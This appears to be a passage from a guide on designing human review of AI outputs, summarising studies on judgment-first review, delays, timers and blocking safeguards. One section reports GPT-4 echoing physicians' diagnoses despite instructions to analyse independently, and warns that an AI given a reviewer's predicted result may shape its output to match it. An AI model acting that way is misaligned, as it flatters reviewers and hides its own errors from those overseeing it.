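3. The software reveals the AI's answer, with any explanation or evidence.
4. If the two answers differ, the screen marks the difference and asks her to keep her answer or change it.
5. She enters a final answer and a final confidence rating.
6. The software logs both of her answers, both ratings, the AI's answer and the time she spent on each step.

Telling reviewers to give their own judgment first doesn't guarantee that they will. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 43 physicians to diagnose written cases, then paste each case and their answers into a customised version of GPT-4. Six departed from the procedure at least once, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers.

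The same trial showed that a chat model can anchor on the reviewer's answers, which a lock doesn't prevent. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician wrote. Its list of diagnoses still contained all three of the physician's in 48% of 29 sampled cases where it was given the physician's answers, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where it wasn't. An AI that repeats the reviewer's ideas is unlikely to expose her mistakes, so the software should generate the AI's answer before giving it hers, or in a separate session that never receives hers.

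The log is useful because two reviewers with the same catch rate can need different help. Suppose each lets through 60 of 100 planted errors. If one first answered 50 of those 60 correctly, she is abandoning good judgments, and changing the screen might help. If the other was wrong from the start on 50 of her 60, she probably needs better evidence, training or help from a colleague.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer, or on one's own

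Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one saw or thought first. A radiologist who knows that the AI suggested a biopsy is likely to look for something that would justify one. If she has to answer first, she must form her own view of the image without knowing what the AI suggested. When she then sees the AI's answer, she can compare it with her own, and if the two differ, she knows that at least one is wrong.

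But she may also anchor on her own answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, list several reasons people resist revising a decision: they have put effort into it, they dislike contradicting themselves, and they look for evidence that they were right. Reopening a finished analysis is also extra work. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than sticking to it, even though reversals improved their results. Buçinca and colleagues add that people sometimes resist advice simply because they didn't ask for it and it contradicts them.

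Fogliato and colleagues found signs of both kinds of anchoring among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight gave their own answers before seeing it. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or higher.

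The cut-off let the researchers measure the influence of the flag itself. A finding with 59% confidence and one with 61% are almost equally likely to be real, but only the second has a flag. At the cut-off, the estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among the AI-first radiologists and by 11 points among the judgment-first group. The difference came mostly from non-critical findings. AI-first radiologists reported 76% of the flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% for the judgment-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder at critical findings regardless of what the AI showed.

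The judgment-first radiologists, however, hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 initial judgments, or about 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI's flags. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the judgment-first radiologists on 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of their disagreements. When these radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. They also called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36%, though with so few radiologists this last difference could be chance.

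Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which experts were most likely to agree. When the AI was wrong about one of these, the judgment-first radiologists were right 66% of the time and the AI-first radiologists 62%. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. If those small differences are real, answering first made radiologists four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. That improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Surprisingly, the extra step did not noticeably lengthen reviews, which averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups.

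People outside medicine also tend to keep their first impressions. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they appeared before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing the summary. According to earlier research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice more the further it is from their own first judgment, although clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed.

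### More errors caught, but no better average

Buçinca and colleagues tested judgment-first review as one of three forcing designs in a 2021 experiment. The 199 participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so a random guess had about a 1% chance of getting both right.

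The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four replacements. Its errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. If it missed the rice, for example, it would suggest replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate. A participant could therefore find the mistake by comparing the list of ingredients with the photograph.

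Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs were:

- **Update:** participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
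- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
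| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, to 27%. That is still far below the 49% who found it with no AI. The share who chose some other wrong ingredient barely changed (27% with ordinary explanations and 26% with forcing), so people who stopped following the AI mostly did so because they had found the right answer.

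Overall performance did not improve, and the difference between 35% and 33% was not statistically significant. On the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, completely right answers rose from 3% to 9%. On the three-quarters where it was right, they fell from about 46% to 41%, calculated from the totals. That drop is approximate and may partly be chance. But because the AI was right on most meals, even a small drop in the keep rate is enough to cancel a large gain in the catch rate in the catch-rate and keep-rate formula.

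The experiment also doesn't show how well judgment-first review works by itself, because the figures combine all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but only about 44 people used each one, and each person saw just three wrong suggestions with it. They could easily have missed a moderate difference between answering first and waiting.

On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs significantly more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64). With the forcing designs, they trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task about equally difficult with both (2.84 and 2.86), and harder without AI (3.66). Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability,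 largely because people who trusted and liked a system less tended to do better when its AI was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that people had to dislike a system to do better with it, since people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

To see who benefited, the researchers divided participants at the median of a four-question measure of need for cognition.

| | High need for cognition: ordinary explanations | High need for cognition: forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary explanations | Low need for cognition: forcing |
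|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |

Both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, and by similar amounts. Only the high group improved significantly on the complete answer or followed the AI's wrong choice significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the gains differ. With forcing, the high group's trust also fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and its wish to use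 the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low group's ratings did not change significantly.

### Giving up a correct first answer

Reviewers who judge first may cling to their own answers, and Schlicker and colleagues found that judging first may not protect even those who start out right. They recruited 48 people (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced physicians) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was a working AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was then right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as another sign that something had broken.

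Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation just before they heard the sound. The other half first listened, answered and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could replay the sound before answering again. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the second group would be better at overriding wrong recommendations.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, with no significant overall difference between the groups. In the last block, the judgment-first group was right 52% of the time and the AI-first group 65%. The AI was wrong on every sound in that block, so these figures are also the groups' catch rates. Always following the AI would have scored zero, while guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%.

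The 12.5-point gap is uncertain. The groups' accuracy changed differently across the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The margin of error on the gap in the last block, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 14 points either way. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answering first failed to help than that it did harm. The AI's collapse was also extreme, and everyone did the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

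The judgment-first group's first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the group's final, assisted answers. Some participants must have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants blamed themselves for the growing disagreement. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Because the procedure never revealed the right answer, a run of disagreements would look much the same to participants whether the AI was failing or they were, and they had been told that the AI was 96% accurate. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly.

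Switching may even have been reasonable, given what they believed. Suppose a physician thinks she is right about 75% of heart sounds and the AI about 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a question with two answers, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89

so she should switch. If the AI's real accuracy has fallen to 50%, the same calculation gives 0.25, and she should keep her answer three times out of four. Making her think first does nothing to correct the 96%. What would help is a current estimate of the AI's accuracy, for example from planted errors or an audit of recent cases, along with her own record on the same kind of case.

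People are more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they have less confidence in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. Someone with an even chance of switching at one level of confidence would have about a 37% chance at one point higher. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it doesn't show that raising people's confidence would make them keep their answers. Still, it is a good reason to log reviewers' confidence in their first answers, because a reviewer whose confidence is falling while her unaided accuracy is steady may soon start giving up correct answers.

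### Small differences in final accuracy

Answering first has a drawback when the AI is much better than the reviewer, because most of the AI answers she resists are right. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial were in roughly that position. Of the 70 who took part, 27 saw GPT-4's analysis first and 43 answered first. They worked through as many as six cases in an hour, and blinded graders scored their diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps.

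The AI-first physicians averaged 85% and the judgment-first physicians 82%. This difference was not significant, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about two points in favour of judgment-first to eight points in favour of AI-first. The judgment-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI, and GPT-4 alone scored about 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first physicians scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. They also spent slightly less time on each case (631 seconds against 688), but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed the procedure.

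The trial did not report results separately for cases where GPT-4 was wrong, so it can't show which order lets more errors through. It does show that people who have committed to an answer will change it under some conditions. After consulting GPT-4, the judgment-first physicians improved their score on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists were far less likely to change their answers, perhaps partly because of how the second stage was designed. GPT-4 listed its agreements and disagreements with the physician and criticised each diagnosis, and the physician then had to revise or keep her answers. The radiologists saw flags and confidence figures and could move on without revisiting their answers.

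In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both orders with larger groups. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases from photographs. Everyone saw 12 images, and the AI got two or three of them wrong. Depending on the group, the AI's answer came with a heatmap, similar images, an explanation written by a language model, or only a confidence figure.

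Their AI-first participants also answered twice: once with the AI's help, and again after another look at the image with the AI's output hidden. Both groups therefore did about the same amount of work, and only the order differed. Final accuracy was almost identical between the two orders, for both the public and the physicians. Ordinary AI-first review doesn't require a second look, so answering before seeing the AI's output may have more of an advantage in practice than it had here.

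Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend judgment-first review, because seeing the AI's judgment first made more people "deferential", meaning that they got at least some cases right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average with AI-first review, although this increase was not significant after statistical adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group given written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, says the timing could determine whether someone catches an error or follows it.

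The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is about four people. The measure also counts physicians who made their own mistakes. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI would have about a 78% chance of getting two cases wrong, and could then be counted as deferential.

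Asking first had its clearest advantage in overall accuracy on a task where the answer was a number. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people on Mechanical Turk to estimate risks from 0% to 100%. One group of 1,156 estimated the risk that criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it, and another group of 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. They compared six arrangements, including no algorithm, the algorithm's estimate alone, and the estimate with an explanation. In both settings, participants made the best predictions when they first gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and estimated again.

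Numerical answers allow a finer measure of reliance:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a reviewer starts at 30%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 45%, the AI's influence on her is 0.5. An influence of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The measure becomes erratic when her first estimate is nearly equal to the AI's, so Green and Chen left out cases where the two estimates were less than five points apart.

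Answering first may have worked better here because participants could move their estimates part of the way toward the algorithm's. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, their average is closer to the truth than at least one of them, and often closer than both. A reviewer choosing between "normal" and "abnormal" can't average the two answers. Even so, Green and Chen's participants did not, under any of the arrangements, rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain from answering first as marginal, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other co-authors, with a similar design, found no difference between the two orders.

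### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment measured. Buçinca and colleagues' result looks favourable in cases where the AI was wrong and neutral on average accuracy. Everett and colleagues reported only scores across all cases, where going against a strong AI is usually a mistake. On the same evidence, a hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses could reasonably choose a different design from one that wants protection against a rare, serious AI failure.

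The results also depend on how good the reviewer's first answer is. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could find the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, while Xu and colleagues' physicians usually had no right answer to preserve. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' unaided accuracy on known AI errors before adopting the design, because that accuracy roughly limits the catch rate.

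Even a good first answer helps only if the reviewer gives it the right weight when she sees the AI's. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, and some of them considered the AI inaccurate; they mostly ignored its answers. Schlicker and colleagues' participants, nearly half of whom had no professional experience, saw a high official accuracy figure for the AI and gave up correct answers. Beliefs about the AI may matter more than experience, since Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect their results, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

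These results favour judgment-first review for short decisions where reviewers are fairly skilled, the AI's errors have serious consequences, and the screen makes disagreements hard to ignore. The second stage should also show the basis for each answer. Xu and colleagues suggest showing more detailed evidence, such as similar past cases, when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, and asking for a second human opinion when the AI has substantially changed the clinician's assessment. These measures would help both when reviewers cling to their first answer and when they defer too readily to the AI, though none of these experiments tested them.

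### Drafts, code and other long outputs

The answers in these experiments were short: an ingredient, a category, a percentage or a few diagnoses. If a reviewer had to write a 20-page report or 600 lines of code before seeing the AI's version, the AI would save her no time. She can commit to a shorter answer first. Before consulting GPT-4, the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed up to three next steps, rather than writing full medical notes. Each case took them about 11 minutes, including the time they spent with the AI.

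For a draft or a program, a reviewer might first sketch what they expect in a few lines. Before opening an AI-written legal memo, a lawyer could note the conclusion she expects and the two or three authorities it should rest on. Before reading a bug fix, a programmer could write down which files she expects it to change. If the fix also changes the login code, she has a specific reason to ask why. But there are often several good ways to write a memo or fix a bug, and a reviewer who has settled on one may reject another that is just as good.

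A list of criteria leaves more room for different solutions. The reviewer writes down what a correct output must contain and what it must not do, then checks each item. In Ma and colleagues' study, 6 of 20 professionals missed that the AI-generated plan removed everyone who had never used Copilot. If those six had first written "must report what share of employees use Copilot", they would have been looking for a number that the plan made it impossible to calculate. But a list can only contain what the reviewer thinks of, and reviewers who work through it mechanically may pay less attention to everything else.

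For code and data analysis, a predicted result is probably the easiest judgment to compare with the output. Before seeing the output, the reviewer writes down what the program should return for an input she chooses, or estimates roughly how large a number should be. If she expects about 400 refunds in a month and the AI's query returns 4,100, she doesn't need to be especially vigilant to notice the difference. Ma and colleagues' participants also failed to notice that 11 AI-built models used the variables that defined leaving to predict which employees would leave. A model like that usually scores close to perfectly. Someone who had written down that 75% accuracy would be a good result would have had reason to suspect a problem at 99%.

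The experiments on judgment-first review do not test these substitutes, so a team should try them on planted errors before relying on them. The reviewer should also keep at least one prediction or test case out of the prompt and use it only to check the output. The AI needs the requirements to do the job, but if the prompt also contains the reviewer's predicted result, the AI may produce an output that matches it, as GPT-4 tended to repeat the physicians' diagnoses.

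## Slowing the review down or withholding the answer

Some designs are less work for the reviewer than judgment-first review because she only has to wait, click a button or take one more step before the AI's output takes effect. A timer, for example, is easy to build and works on outputs of any length.

### Four ways to hold a reviewer up

Take an insurance clerk who reviews an AI's recommendations to pay or refuse claims. Her software could slow her down at four different points.

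| Design | What happens | What she can do meanwhile | How she can get through without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | The claim opens at once, and the recommendation appears after 30 seconds | Read the claim and form her own view | Look away until the recommendation appears, then accept it |
| Answer on request | The recommendation stays hidden until she clicks | Work on the claim for as long as she likes, or decide it without the AI | Click as soon as the claim opens |
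| Minimum review time | She sees everything, but the approve button doesn't work for 30 seconds | Check the recommendation against the claim | Decide in three seconds and wait |
| Block | She approves, but no money goes out until she takes a further step, such as phoning a supervisor | Reconsider, or gather what the further step requires | Treat the step as a formality, or abandon the claim |

All four make the review longer, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in what the clerk knows or has decided when the delay comes. While the recommendation is hidden, she can form a view without its influence. Under a minimum review time, she already knows the recommendation and may spend the 30 seconds finding reasons to agree with it. A block comes after she has made up her mind, so its value depends almost entirely on what the further step requires her to do.

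### Delaying the AI's answer

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park, Barber and colleagues asked whether waiting for an algorithm helps people judge its advice. Park's thesis on the same question, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes online and in-person experiments in which separate groups did simple visual recognition tasks with a faster or a slower algorithm. People followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithms were slower. In interviews, participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

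A designer would hope for this result, since it should improve both the keep rate and the catch rate. But the task suited a wait, because someone looking at a simple image can make her own estimate in a few seconds. A reviewer waiting ten seconds for a summary of an 80-page contract can't do much in that time.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) saw little sign of this kind of reflection in people using a language model. They gave 240 people writing or advice tasks to do with GPT-4o and delayed the start of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The task description stayed on the screen throughout. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five mentioned using the time productively, for instance by rereading the instructions. That is probably an undercount, because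 the survey didn't ask directly how people used the wait. Still, the length of the delay made no detectable difference to how often people prompted the model or copied its text.

The delay did change how thoughtful people found the replies, although the same model wrote them all. They rated them 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness after 2-second waits and about 6.1 after 9 or 20 seconds. A reviewer could therefore think better of an answer because the software made her wait for it. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found the opposite for algorithms that predict things like sales or sports results. In their nine studies, the 1,928 participants consistently thought less of slow predictions, according to Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*.

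In both cases, people drew conclusions from a delay that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The wording on the waiting screen can encourage this. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which the message "Analyzing your request..." increased trust. It would be more honest to tell the reviewer that the answer is ready and that the pause is for reading the case, though neither team tested such a message.

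The way an answer appears after the wait also affects how people judge it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a model had already answered the same question, the site sometimes showed its stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one word by word. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. They were choosing between chatbots, not reviewing answers for errors, but the result suggests that a team shouldn't change the way answers appear partway through a test of friction.

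When visitors watched answers being written, they gave slower answers no detectable extra credit. But each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Follow-up questions are one way to probe a doubtful answer, so delays could discourage some checking.

### Answers on request and reviews against the clock

An on-request design relies on the reviewer to know when she needs help. She will probably click for the AI's answer when she feels unsure, so nothing challenges her confident mistakes. If she clicks immediately on every case, she is back to AI-first review with an extra click. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, the on-request screen did not differ detectably from the 30-second wait or from answering first.

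Withholding the AI's answers on some cases may also make people trust its answers more on the others. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, call this a scarcity effect. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation at the start of only some cases, chosen at random, followed its bad recommendations on those cases more often than participants who saw one at the start of every case. The effect appeared only without time pressure. It may also differ when reviewers choose which answers to see.

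The study was mainly designed to test the effects of deadlines. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and some of them had two timers on the screen. One timer counted down the session. The other showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, but participants could continue.

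| | AI-first, no timers | AI-first, timers | Judgment-first, no timers | Judgment-first, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (second-best medicine counts half) | 77% | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Seconds per case | 76 | 41 | 79 | 55 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong or second-best | 41% | 59% | 36% | 44% |

Without timers, the differences between the AI-first and judgment-first designs were small enough to be due to chance. With timers, AI-first participants were significantly faster and followed significantly more bad recommendations, but average scores were similar. At these speeds, a reviewer could complete about 29 AI-first cases or 22 judgment-first cases in 20 minutes. The AI-first reviewer would earn about 22 points instead of 17, but would also follow about seven bad recommendations instead of four.

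People may keep working quickly after time pressure ends. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who started without timers and then worked with them stayed faster once the timers were removed. If office work is similar, careful review may not return as soon as a team lifts a deadline.

In an experiment on longer work, the time available also determined whether late access helped. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision in either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a language model from the start, some only in the final third, and some not at all. With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays than those who had the model from the start. With 10 minutes, the result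 was reversed. The late-access group then had nearly seven minutes alone and just over three with the model, which was apparently too little for either part. These people were writing with an AI rather than reviewing its output, but a reviewer who can't finish her own analysis before the answer appears is in a similar position.

### Setting a minimum review time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing a minimum review time. The researchers asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, based on facts such as past failures and absences. Participants practised on 15 students, were told that the AI was 85% accurate, and then judged 36 more students while seeing its prediction. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to make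 it wrong.

Participants rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time apparently helped them reject predictions they had reason to doubt without making them more likely to disagree in general.

But each time slot was both a minimum and a maximum, so participants given 25 seconds had to stay longer than those given 10 and were also under less time pressure. The lower pressure may account for all of the improvement, in which case forcing an unhurried reviewer to stay on the page would achieve nothing. Only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all their time.

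Rastogi and colleagues then asked whether a team with limited time should give more of it to cases where the AI is less confident. If *s* is the share of low-confidence cases, *t̄* the average time available per case and *t*ₕ the time for a high-confidence case, each low-confidence case can have

*t*ₗ = [*t̄* − (1 − *s*)·*t*ₕ] / *s*

If the average is 17.5 seconds per case and high-confidence cases get the 10-second minimum, each low-confidence case gets 25 seconds when half the cases are low-confidence, and 47.5 seconds when only a fifth are. Rastogi and colleagues prove that this allocation is best if extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. They tested it on 479 people, who could see three facts about each student that the AI didn't have.

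| Group | Seconds per case | Right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence | Right on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI had low confidence | 10 or 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time alone hardly helped. People who had 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases caught about as many of the AI's errors as those who had 17.5. They did better when the screen also told them that the AI's confidence was low, but no group saw this label without the extra time, so the label alone may explain the improvement. Even with both, they did 18 points worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI. If a reviewer could have got a case right alone, hiding the AI's answer would probably have protected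 her more than giving her extra time with it.

Unexpectedly, people given 10 seconds on high-confidence cases agreed with the AI less often (84%) than the groups that averaged 17.5 seconds (88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed they got extra time only when the AI was doing badly, and began to distrust it generally. Showing participants the AI's confidence reduced the problem. Reviewers will try to interpret a timer that varies from case to case, so the screen should explain why it varies.

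### When a block delays treatment

Hospital ordering systems warn clinicians about dangerous drug combinations, but clinicians ignore many of the warnings. In August 2006, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues began a randomised trial of a stronger measure at two Philadelphia hospitals. They tested it on orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together the two drugs can cause severe bleeding. The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the usual practice or a "nearly hard stop", which "essentially prevented co-prescribing", according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

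The clinicians' 8,826 orders for one drug or the other set off 342 alerts, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, the block succeeded on 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) and the usual practice on 20 of 148 (13.5%), a change in behaviour that few other forms of friction have matched.

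After six months the university's review board stopped the trial. Four patients in the block group had needed one of the drugs immediately and had not received it in time. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

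The ten-minute measure could not have revealed the problem, because a clinician who gives up on a necessary drug counts as a success just like one who gives up on a dangerous combination. At the control group's rate, the block group would have had about 26 successes without the block, so the block added about 85, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the block did more good than harm depends on how many of the 85 would otherwise have led to bleeding, which can't be determined from a count of orders.

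Most prescribing alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the Philadelphia trial, it mentions one other study with a harmful result. After a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, surgical wound infections increased.

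In Philadelphia the software was checking a human's order, whereas in AI review a human usually checks the software's. The risk is the same, because a block assumes that doing nothing is safe. Let *q* be the share of blocked actions that really are wrong, *H* the harm from letting a wrong one through and *D* the harm from delaying a right one. If the block stops every wrong action, it pays when

*q*·*H* > (1 − *q*)·*D*

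When a coding agent asks to delete a customer database, a ten-minute block makes sense even if most such requests are legitimate, because deletion may be permanent and the delay does little harm. But if the agent has found an intruder and asks to cut off their access, the same delay may give the intruder enough time to do damage. Averages can mislead here, because *D* was probably small for most of the Philadelphia patients and very large for a few. A block is most dangerous when the right action is occasionally urgent and the software cannot recognise when it is.

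### What an emergency bypass must include

Reviewers need a way to bypass the block immediately in urgent cases. The blocking screen should show this option, since a clinician with a sick patient won't search a manual for it. One person must be able to use it at any hour without waiting for a supervisor. Using it should require no more than a short reason chosen from a list, with the full explanation left for later.

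The bypass should release only the action in question, so that one emergency doesn't switch off the protection for the rest of the day. It should also alert a second person, who reviews the case within the hour and can still reverse a mistaken decision. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a Japanese hospital's system that let physicians override alerts with a password. Entering a password is fast and records who took responsibility, but it doesn't prompt anyone else to check the decision.

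Some reviewers won't use the bypass because they misjudge the urgency or think somebody else is handling the case. A blocked action therefore needs a named owner and a deadline, after which the software alerts someone with the authority to decide. A delay of three days suggests that the Philadelphia patients had no such protection. The team should also rehearse the bypass and time it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI systems that write and test software, recommends similar drills for the control that halts a system. Nobody should have to get past a block to use that control.

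### Choosing the delay and watching what reviewers do

A team should base the length of a delay on how long the work takes. Rastogi and colleagues ran a short pilot before they chose their 10- to 25-second slots. A team could time reviewers on planted errors and set the minimum delay near the time the fastest reliable reviewers need. A longer delay holds up people who have already finished. The right delay will vary with the output. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word memo takes two and a half minutes to read, so a 30-second timer can't ensure that anyone has read it.

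The case should stay visible and usable during the wait, so that the reviewer can scroll, open documents and take notes. Tan and colleagues cite guidelines that say people can stay focused for about 10 seconds and are likely to switch to something else from about 15. Those figures describe people waiting for a computer to respond, whereas a reviewer can spend the wait reading the claim. Often no artificial delay is necessary. If a model takes 20 seconds to produce its answer, the software can show the reviewer the case in the meantime instead of a spinning icon.

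Teams should decide in advance how to handle deadlines. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available, which should exceed what a competent reviewer needs. If she needs four minutes and the system allows two, a compulsory pause only uses up some of those two minutes. The team then has to send her fewer cases, add reviewers, or let the AI act alone within fixed limits. If the team keeps a delay before the AI's answer, it should also protect the time reviewers have afterwards to revise their own. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier research by Cao and others in which people with less time to revise their first answer usually relied on the AI less, which is a disadvantage when the AI is right.

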